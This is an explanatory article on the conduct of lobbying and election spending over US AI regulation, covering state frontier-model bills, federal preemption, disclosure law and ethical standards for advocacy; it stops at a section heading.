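# Standards of political conduct in lobbying and campaigning over AI regulation

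## The AI bills in dispute and who campaigns over them

Since 2024, legislators in the United States have tried to write binding rules for artificial intelligence, and companies, investors, nonprofits and wealthy donors have campaigned to pass, weaken or stop them. These campaigners lobby officials, buy advertising, pay online creators, go to court and spend on elections. Outsiders judge all sides by standards of political conduct. These rules and norms cover whether claims are true, whether the public can see who paid, how separate outside spenders are from candidates, how campaigners treat opponents, and whether what a company asks for in private matches what it says in public.

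The campaigners fall roughly into two sides. The light-regulation side opposes most state AI laws or wants to replace them with one lenient federal rule. The pro-regulation side wants binding laws on AI safety or accountability. Both sides include AI developers.

### The state bills

Much of the dispute concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how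 risky their actual use was.

Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires much less than his earlier bill. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The new law drops the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care.

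New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025, sponsored in the Assembly by the Democrat Alex Bores, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The signed version requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In 2026 Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier-model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

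### The fight over preemption

Opponents of these laws can fight them state by state, but they have also repeatedly asked Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and gave up, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. That December President Donald Trump issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. An executive order cannot void a state statute by itself, so the administration still needed Congress.

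In March 2026 the White House set out its own division of state and federal power over AI. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This restriction would cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

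Two drafts later that year offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which would create federal duties for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would override state laws on developing AI for three years but leave laws on its use alone. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about dangerous systems. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the override could reach three state laws on frontier developers. In September Senate negotiators went further. Their draft would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding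 state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The 2025 moratorium had offered the states' defenders no federal rules. Within about sixteen months, negotiators were offering rules that were stricter, on paper, than the state laws they would replace.

None of these proposals had become law when the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), also a Reuters report, lists the measures they plan to introduce: independent testing of advanced systems, clearer liability for AI companies, and protection for consumers against rising electricity costs from data centers. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both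 chambers. Democrats could try to add AI provisions to bills that must pass every year.

Both camps see an opportunity in the new Congress. In a letter his office released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the contenders for majority leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that light regulation is the realistic outcome because any bill must survive a veto.

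### Who campaigns, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047 and argues that rules for frontier models should be federal. Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own models, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, take a similar position. All three have objected that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. This is a serious objection for a small firm selling AI products in fifty states, but a weaker one against SB 53, whose main duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

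Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the main developer on the other side. It gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments, endorsed SB 53, and funds election campaigning for AI safeguards. Its opponents say it wants rules that are harder for its rivals to meet than for itself, which Anthropic denies.

Each camp has a political network. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. Leading the Future finances two other super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, and has an offshoot, Build American AI, that advertises about legislation. Its first prominent target was Bores, the sponsor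 of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta has its own super PACs, and Pluribus News' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (2025) counted two within weeks of Leading the Future's launch.

Public First is the pro-regulation counterpart. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set it up as a nonprofit with allied super PACs for each party, and Anthropic is a major donor.

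Other pro-regulation groups work mainly on the bills themselves. Encode, which began as a youth organization, co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means it helped develop and promote the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI. It became widely known for its 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models.

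Watchdog groups supply much of the evidence about the other participants. Campaign Legal Center works on election law, files complaints with regulators and argues for tighter limits on money in politics. The Midas Project monitors AI companies. Its head, Tyler Johnston, traced the work of a contractor for Build American AI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI. Neither group is neutral, since both want the industry to change its behavior, so their documents deserve more weight than their characterizations.

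The rhetoric often omits the split among developers. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more accountability from AI companies. He told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog on federal agencies, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which quotes him, also notes that some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic's donations to Public First alone make "all" wrong, though the light-regulation side has far more corporate backers.

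### Channels of influence

The oldest channel is meeting officials. Companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter, and 2026 has been a record year for the younger firms. These are the second-quarter figures, from April to June, as compiled in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
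|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, nearly triple its earlier level, and OpenAI reported $2.22 million, nearly double its own, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic, which asks for regulation, outspent OpenAI, its closest rival, in Washington in both quarters. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put the first-quarter sums at $1.6 million and $1 million. Both companies spent much less than Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech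 lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The growth continued from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to POGO. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The upward trend is solid, but the two groups' totals differ too much to combine in one series.

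Companies report one total for everything they lobby on, so none of these sums measures spending on safety bills alone. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in a single year while it was trying to win back the right to sell advanced chips to China. Anthropic's lobbyists spent the second quarter on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards, and they met lawmakers in both chambers and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, but it counts a lobbyist who reported the subject once the same as one who worked on nothing else. The federal reports also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed.

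Public advertising influences officials indirectly, through their voters. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI launched in autumn 2025 and planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state rules. Urging the public to press officials about a bill is called grassroots lobbying. Federal lobbying law largely does not require groups to disclose it, so there is no table like the one above for it.

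A slower method is to fund the trade associations, think tanks, university researchers and advocacy nonprofits that officials consult. Companies and pro-regulation philanthropists both do this. The worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues map the industry's interference in regulation and what they call government complicity in it.

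Companies can challenge a law in court after it passes. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, sued California in December 2025 over a statute that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A company in a lawsuit can also demand documents from outsiders. In 2025, during its case against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits that had criticized it.

The last channel, election spending, influences who will vote on the bills. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the two biggest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million by the summer. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that technology interests also put tens of millions of dollars into California state races that could shape the state's rules on AI and data centers.

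### Three sources of standards

People who call this conduct improper may be appealing to different kinds of standards. The first is the law, which includes statutes on lobbying, elections and advertising that agencies and courts enforce with penalties. The second is a standard the campaigner has accepted, such as a professional code or a company's pledge to publish its political donations. The ethics code of the Public Relations Society of America, for instance, tells members to reveal whose interests they represent, and it treats a letter-writing campaign for an undisclosed client as misconduct even where no statute forbids it. Such codes bind only those who sign up to them, and the usual sanction is embarrassment. The third is a moral standard, which critics can invoke without anyone's prior consent but can enforce only by persuasion.

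In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), on the 2026 elections, Campaign Legal Center calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. The center objects that such sums drown out ordinary voters, and it counts Anthropic's money along with that of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders. Giving on this scale is legal because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* treats independent political spending as protected speech. The center acknowledges this by asking for that framework to be overturned. A donor can therefore meet the legal standard but fail the center's moral one, and can answer that the moral standard is mistaken because spending money to persuade voters is an exercise of free speech.

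The same organization also complained to the Federal Election Commission that the super PACs American Mission and Think Big had hidden who received their money by routing over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. The complaint depends on the payment records and the reporting rules, not on whether $180 million is a healthy amount to spend.

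## What the law requires of lobbyists and election spenders

American law restricts little of this spending. It mostly requires spenders to report it, and how much the public learns depends on the route the money takes. This is because the First Amendment protects the rights to speak and to petition the government. Courts treat lobbying and political advertising as exercises of those rights and let legislatures burden them only for good reason, but a duty to report is a fairly light burden. When the Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it stressed that Congress had prohibited nothing and had asked only for the names of paid lobbyists and their funders and the sums involved. *Grassroots Lobbying*, a 2008 legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, quotes the passage.

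### Federal lobbying reports

The current statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, defines a lobbyist as someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20% of that work time on lobbying over any three months. A contact is a communication on the client's behalf with a member of Congress, a congressional aide, the president or a senior executive branch official about legislation or policy. Research and planning for contacts count towards the 20%.

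An example in the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) shows how narrow the definition of a lobbyist is. One lawyer at a firm spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and talks to officials, while her colleague spends 25% but talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns. Chief executives usually don't meet the definition either. The head of an AI company who flies in to see senators rarely spends a fifth of their time on lobbying, so the company need not name them in its reports, though a registered company must include the cost of the trip in its total lobbying expenses.

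Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has had to register for a client once that client pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter. For an organization with its own lobbyists, the threshold is $16,000 in quarterly lobbying expenses. Registrants must file quarterly reports that list their lobbying income or spending to the nearest $10,000, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. They don't have to disclose which officials they met or which side they took, so a report would show that a company lobbied the Senate on a preemption bill but not what it asked senators to do.

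The totals are also less comparable than the usual rankings suggest. Two companies that spend the same amounts on the same activities can report different totals, because a company may use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state and grassroots lobbying. A company that uses this definition cannot subtract that spending from its total.

The maximum penalties are a civil fine of $200,000 and, for someone who breaks the law "knowingly and corruptly", five years in prison. In practice, federal prosecutors in Washington mostly write to people who have failed to file required reports. Congressional officials referred 3,566 such failures to them from 2015 through 2024, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. About 63% were still pending in December 2024.

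### Why grassroots lobbying escapes

Only direct contacts trigger the duty to register. According to the Congressional Research Service, an organization that spends millions urging voters to call Congress does not have to file anything if it never contacts Congress itself. Even a registered company does not have to report the full cost of such a campaign. In another example from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a corporation hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and a second to place advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The corporation must report the cost of the plan but not the media fees, which are usually larger.

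Congress came close to changing this in 2007. A Senate ethics bill would have required registered lobbyists to report paid grassroots work and firms to register if clients paid them more than a set amount for it. Senators struck the provision on the floor. The American Civil Liberties Union had urged them to, arguing in *Support Bennett Amendment S.A. 20 to S.1* that the provision would redefine advocacy groups' ordinary communications with the public as lobbying.

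Some case law supports the objection. The Supreme Court barred Alabama from demanding the NAACP's membership list and struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But a company that hires a firm to generate calls to Congress differs greatly from a civil rights group facing reprisals or a lone pamphleteer. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a narrow disclosure law for paid grassroots campaigns would probably survive, with exceptions for groups whose members could show a real risk of harassment. Congress's decision not to require disclosure of grassroots lobbying is therefore largely political.

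### California and New York ask for more

The two states that passed the best-known frontier-model laws both regulate lobbying more broadly than federal law does. In California, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they spend a third of their paid time in a month communicating directly with officials, so in that respect the state's test for individuals is looser than the federal one. Its rules on spending are stricter. A company that employs lobbyists must also report its other payments to influence legislation, including payments for urging other people to contact officials. An organization with no lobbyist must file once such spending reaches $5,000 in a quarter.

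New York treats a public appeal as lobbying when it takes a position on a bill and calls on the audience to contact officials. Lobbyists there must report every two months if they expect to earn or spend more than $5,000 in a year. A group must generally name the donors who gave it more than $2,500 if it spends more than $15,000 a year on lobbying in New York and lobbying makes up at least 3% of its spending. Charities are exempt, and other groups can seek an exemption if naming donors would expose them to harm. No federal lobbying rule requires an organization that only advertises to name its donors.

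California's Political Reform Act also forbids lobbyists to deceive officials about a material fact relevant to a bill, or to try to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor". The second prohibition bans astroturfing, the practice of making paid advocacy look spontaneous. But it applies to lobbyists and lobbying firms, so it does not cover an advertising agency that never contacts an official.

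### Who may spend on elections

Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates or parties, but it cannot bar them from spending independently. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporate independent expenditures, which are advertisements and other messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate. The majority reasoned that spending no candidate controls does not lead to corruption. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that gifts to a group that only spends independently do not corrupt either. That decision created the super PAC. Under an older restriction that still matters to AI developers, a company with a federal contract may not give to a super PAC, though its executives may give their own money.

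Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* also upheld disclosure requirements. Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year, in monthly or quarterly reports, and must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours near an election. For disbursements over $200, they must report the recipient, date, amount and purpose, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022). Whether they must also list a recipient's subcontractors depends on the relationship between the recipient and the subcontractors, which is the main issue in the center's later complaint about payments to Delaware companies.

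These duties mostly apply to express advocacy, meaning messages that tell people how to vote. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), giving examples such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat". An issue advertisement discusses a policy and may name a politician, but does not ask for votes. "Call Senator Smith and tell her to stop the AI bill" is an issue advertisement, even if Smith is running for re-election. Congress later regulated some issue advertisements too. Sponsors must file a report and include a disclaimer once they spend more than $10,000 on broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. That rule does not cover online advertising.

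The disclaimer on an election advertisement must state who paid for the advertisement and whether a candidate authorized it. Only some state laws also require it to name the payer's donors. A viewer who sees that Think Big paid for an advertisement has to trace its funding through Leading the Future's filings to learn that Andreessen Horowitz is a donor.

A 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organization, discloses much less to the public than a super PAC. It may lobby without limit and may spend on elections if that is not its primary activity. Every year it must publish a tax return showing its income, spending, officers' pay, larger grants and highest-paid contractors. It does not have to publish its donors' names and, since 2020, has not had to give them to the tax authorities. If it pays for express advocacy, it must report this to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and name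 donors who gave for election purposes, but donors who gave for general purposes can stay anonymous. Axios reported, for example, that the nonprofit Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors.

### The test for coordination

Election spending can be unlimited only if it is independent of the candidate's campaign. In 2025 and 2026 an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 per election, according to JD Supra's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026*, and a super PAC may give a candidate nothing. The law treats an advertisement that a super PAC coordinates with a campaign as a contribution to that campaign, so the advertisement is unlawful whatever it costs.

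Spending is coordinated, in the FEC's definition, when someone makes it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate or party, or at their request or suggestion. For advertisements the agency applies a test with three parts, and an advertisement must meet all of them:

- **Payment.** Someone other than the candidate or party paid for it.
- **Content.** It contains express advocacy or its functional equivalent, or reuses campaign material, or names a candidate to the relevant voters shortly before an election. For House and Senate candidates this last window is 90 days.
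- **Conduct.** The candidate asked for it, took a material part in decisions about it or discussed it substantially with the payer. The test also covers a vendor or former employee whom both sides have used within 120 days and who passes on inside information about the campaign's plans.

Suppose a super PAC runs an advertisement in a congresswoman's district praising her vote on AI two months before she faces reelection. The advertisement meets the first two parts of the coordination test. The third depends on private conversations, and the super PAC is safe if it worked from her public statements. *Coordinated Communications* (2010), the Federal Register notice that revised the test, kept the rules on shared vendors and former staff. These rules are stricter for the spender than for the candidate. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, if a shared vendor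 leaks the campaign's plans, the advertisement can count as a contribution by the super PAC, but the candidate has not accepted one unless the campaign itself took part.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the federal caps on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates (*National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*). The caps had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House race and reached about $4.1 million for a Senate race. The majority held that the government may limit campaign money only to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption (the exchange of money for official acts) or its appearance. They reasoned that other rules already guard against that, including limits on gifts to candidates, disclosure, and a ban on evading those limits by earmarking a gift to a party for one candidate. Justice Elena Kagan, writing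 for the three dissenters, replied that a donor who can give a candidate only $7,000 directly can now give the party as much as half a million dollars to cover that candidate's bills.

In a footnote, the Court left in place the limits on coordination between candidates and outside groups such as super PACs, partly because parties have an especially strong interest in working with their candidates. But wealthy AI investors can now fund a party that plans its advertisements with the candidate. The majority repeated that Congress may not restrict spending to equalize influence or to reduce donors' access to officials, so Campaign Legal Center's objection that AI money drowns out ordinary voters cannot justify a cap unless the Court changes its mind. Enforcement of the remaining limits is uncertain because in 2025 the FEC lost the quorum it needs, as Garrett (2025) recounts in *Federal Election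 Commission*.

### Lawful pressure and lawful falsehood

The right to petition protects companies that lobby together, even when their aim is to hurt a competitor. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws against trucking. The railroads' publicity firm had placed material under the names of apparently independent groups. The Supreme Court condemned the deception but ruled for the railroads, because antitrust law does not apply to efforts to influence legislation. Together with *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the case established the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which lower courts have extended to claims outside antitrust law. Under the doctrine, OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz can campaign together for preemption without breaking antitrust law, and Anthropic can campaign for a law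 that burdens its rivals. The doctrine does not cover shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor with litigation.

Much outright lying is also legal. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors. The defendant, a California water board member, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority held that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. The other two preferred a more flexible test but warned that punishing lies is especially risky in politics, where officials could use the power selectively.

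Courts have struck down several state laws against false campaign statements. A federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's law on false claims about ballot questions in 2014, Massachusetts's highest court voided a similar statute in 2015, and another federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law on false claims about candidates in 2016. The judges accepted that campaign lies can do harm, but objected that opponents could use a complaint to force a speaker to answer to officials just before a vote. They also considered rebuttal a less restrictive remedy. An advertisement that misdescribes an AI bill is therefore usually lawful, even if its sponsor knows the description is false.

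The law limits some false statements, but most of these limits don't fit claims about bills well. Fraud statutes cover lies told to obtain money or property, which is the ground on which the US government won its racketeering case against the tobacco companies. Defamation requires a false statement that damages an identifiable person or organization, and a public figure must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Because a bill is neither a person nor an organization, its sponsor could sue over a false claim that they took a bribe, but not over a false claim about what the bill says.

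Whether lying to an official is a crime depends partly on the setting. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction. The *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* restored the offense's application to the legislative branch, but only for administrative matters, including legally required filings, and for authorized investigations or reviews. The statute therefore covers a lobbyist who falsifies a quarterly report. It appears not to cover a lobbyist who lies to a senator over coffee, saying that a bill would outlaw open-source software, though telling the same lie to a federal agency considering the issue could be a crime. A lobbyist who told it to a state official in Sacramento would be subject to California's ban on deceiving officials.

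### One million dollars by five routes

Suppose a company opposes an AI safety bill in Congress, and the bill's supporters are also trying to put the same rules on the ballot in California. The company has no federal contracts. It spends $200,000 on each of five routes: an outside lobbying firm, a 501(c)(4) that runs advertisements against the bill, a super PAC, online creators paid through an agency to criticize the bill, and a California committee that opposes the ballot measure. The creators don't mention any candidate.

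| Route | What the public learns | When | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firm | The company's name, the fee, the bill, the lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies contacted | 20 days after the quarter ends | Quarterly lobbying report |
| Nonprofit issue ads | The nonprofit's total income and spending, without the company's name | Up to ten and a half months after the nonprofit's financial year ends | Annual tax return |
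| Super PAC | The company's gift, and which candidates the committee spent on | Gift: next monthly or quarterly report. Large ad purchases: 24 or 48 hours | FEC reports |
| Paid creators | Nothing | Never | None |
| Ballot committee | The company's name, the sum and the measure | 10 business days, or 24 hours in the last 90 days before the vote | California contribution report |

Public filings link the company to $600,000 of the $1 million. They identify the bill or the measure for only $400,000 of that, because a super PAC reports which candidates it supports or opposes, not which policy its donors care about. Its ads might not mention AI. If the company instead gave its super PAC money through the nonprofit, the FEC report could list the nonprofit as the donor, and the amount traceable to the company would fall to $400,000.

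A diligent reporter could learn a little more from public records. Television stations must keep public files on advertisements about national legislative issues, including the sponsor and the price, but here the files would name the nonprofit as the sponsor. If the nonprofit had paid the creators' agency directly, its tax return might list the agency among its highest-paid contractors. Federal disclosure rules leave out much of the paid work that creators do, which gives a company that wants to hide its role an obvious reason to use them.

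Of the five routes, the ballot committee involves the most disclosure. California requires such a committee to include its sponsor in its name and to list its largest donors of $50,000 or more in its advertisements. The disclosure rules also cover the owners of limited liability companies. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed in connection with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, lists OpenAI Global, LLC as the 99% owner of OpenAI's operating company, and Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the owners behind OpenAI Global.

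If the bill were instead before the New York legislature, any of the nonprofit's advertisements that asked people to contact legislators would be reportable lobbying, and the nonprofit would generally have to name the company as a donor. The creators' posts could also count as reportable lobbying if they made the same appeal.

### What the European Union would reveal

In the EU, both lobbyists and officials disclose lobbying. The Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, Council and Commission now run under a 2021 agreement, covers direct and indirect attempts to influence EU policy, including communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives. Lobbyists must register before certain activities, such as meeting a European commissioner, and the heaviest sanction is removal from the register. Registered companies list the legislative proposals they follow and estimate their annual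 lobbying costs within a range. Commissioners, senior officials and members of the Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, which US quarterly reports do not list.

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence a legislative process as well as an election, so it does not draw the American distinction between issue advertisements and express advocacy. Each advertisement must carry a label identifying the sponsor, any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or legislative process concerned. An accompanying notice must state the sums spent and name the payer if it is not the sponsor. Personal opinions are exempt, but a creator who is paid to post against a bill is probably covered.

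If the company spent its million against an EU law, the lobbying firm, the nonprofit's advertisements and the creators would all leave a public trace. A donor to the nonprofit could still go unnamed if it neither controlled the group nor paid for a particular advertisement. The register narrows that gap by requiring nonprofits that do not represent commercial interests to name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. A group with a budget below €2 million would therefore have to name the donor of a €200,000 gift, but a larger group might not. The super PAC and ballot routes have no direct EU equivalent because national law governs campaign finance and referendums. France, for example, bans corporate gifts to parties and candidates.

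The European rules have drawbacks too. The register's figures are annual, self-declared and approximate, whereas American reports on direct lobbying come out sooner and are more exact. The advertising regulation has reduced the amount of political advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025 because they considered the rules unworkable, so neither an AI company nor a small group opposing it could buy one on their platforms.

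## What fair advocacy asks beyond the law

A company can lawfully pay for a false advertisement about an AI bill and keep its name off the advertisement. Most writers on the ethics of lobbying would condemn that. They disagree more about whether an advocate may argue purely for selfish ends if the argument is honest.

### Three accounts of what advocates owe

On the adversarial view, a lobbyist works much like a courtroom lawyer: each side argues for its own interest, opponents expose the weak points, and legislators decide. *The Law and Ethics of K Street* (Ostas, 2007) quotes a defender of this view, the Washington lawyer Thomas Susman. When asked to weigh cheap hydroelectric power against unspoiled rivers, Susman said the choice was "Congress's role, not mine". Another lobbyist said more bluntly, "My job is to advance the interests of my association or client. Period."

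Ostas accepts this where the contest has two sides. But a court has opposing counsel, an impartial judge, a formal record and a right of appeal. Lobbying guarantees none of these, and often only one side takes part, because lobbying is worthwhile only for people with a lot at stake. He imagines a legislature revising the licensing rules for morticians while nobody except the morticians' own association pays attention. Ostas thinks it would be wrong for the association to ask for needlessly strict standards that keep newcomers out and raise its members' profits. He thinks one-sided advocacy is fine in a debate as public as the one over embryonic stem cells.

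AI bills can resemble either case. SB 1047 had organized campaigns for and against it, much like the stem cell debate. A late change to one definition in a budget bill, which only one company's lawyers have noticed, is closer to the morticians' licensing rules.

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath asks why people tolerate competition. Runners who train for a race force their rivals to train too, so everyone works harder than they would like, but society accepts this because spectators benefit. When one athlete takes steroids, the others must also take them to keep up, but the drugs damage their health. Sending someone to injure a rival, as the figure skater Tonya Harding did in 1994, defeats the purpose of the contest.

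Heath's market failures approach applies this reasoning to business. Competing for profit is acceptable because it benefits other people, for instance by producing prices that reflect scarcity. In a market failure, competition does not deliver those benefits, perhaps because customers cannot judge a product or because outsiders bear part of its cost. Profit made from such a failure lacks that justification, and a firm that lobbies to preserve the failure is pursuing the same profit by political means. A review of Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the resulting rules. Firms should not seek tariffs or other protection, erect barriers to entry, or oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections.

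These rules constrain both sides of the AI dispute. Suppose an advanced model could injure people who never bought it. A developer that fights liability to avoid paying for those injuries breaks the rule against opposing corrective regulation. A developer that backs a safety law because smaller rivals could not afford to comply breaks the rule on barriers to entry. But outsiders can rarely apply either rule without first deciding whether the bill is a good one. A bill may address a real market failure and still be badly designed, so a company that opposes it might be protecting an unjustified profit or might be right, and its public conduct could look the same in both cases.

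Other critics attack the theory itself. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that it permits significant harms even in perfectly competitive markets. They add that in real markets it demands too much if firms must achieve efficiency and too little if they may give up on it. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* objects that rent-seeking, the pursuit of profit through political favors, is a failure of government rather than of markets. This objection matters for lobbying because legislatures do not exist to produce efficient prices, so a standard for political conduct has to draw on what legislatures are for.

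On the deliberative view, advocates owe officials and the public reasons that they can check. A version of this view appears in the seven Woodstock Principles, which a research center at Georgetown University drew up after a three-year study that included interviews with Washington lobbyists. The principles require lobbyists to consider the common good as well as the client's interests. Lobbyists must give policymakers accurate information about who the client is and what a proposal would do, and they may not conceal the client from others who shape public opinion. The principles also condemn attacks on a person's character and "phantom issues" that distract from a bill's real effects. Santa Clara University's *Lobbying Ethics* notes that the principles may cover work that the federal lobbying statute leaves out, such as congressional testimony and general public relations.

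Ostas defends the common-good requirement on the grounds that law works by force. He argues that markets can run on self-interest because buyers and sellers choose to deal with each other, but that a benefit to one's own company does not justify using force on other people. Susman objected that the common good gives a lobbyist no measurable guide. Ostas concedes that philosophers have argued over the idea for centuries, but thinks that open dialogue among everyone affected can sometimes substitute for an agreed definition.

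Any competent lobbyist can invent a public-interest reason for a selfish demand, but even an insincere reason is useful because opponents can test it. If a company says that a bill would outlaw open-source software, anyone can check that claim against the bill's text.

All three accounts give grounds for condemning deception. It stops the adversarial contest from working, because opponents cannot correct an error they never see or point out the interest of a sponsor they cannot identify. Heath would object that it exploits other people's ignorance. On the deliberative view, it would be wrong because it offers people reasons that are not real.

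### What the codes require, and of whom

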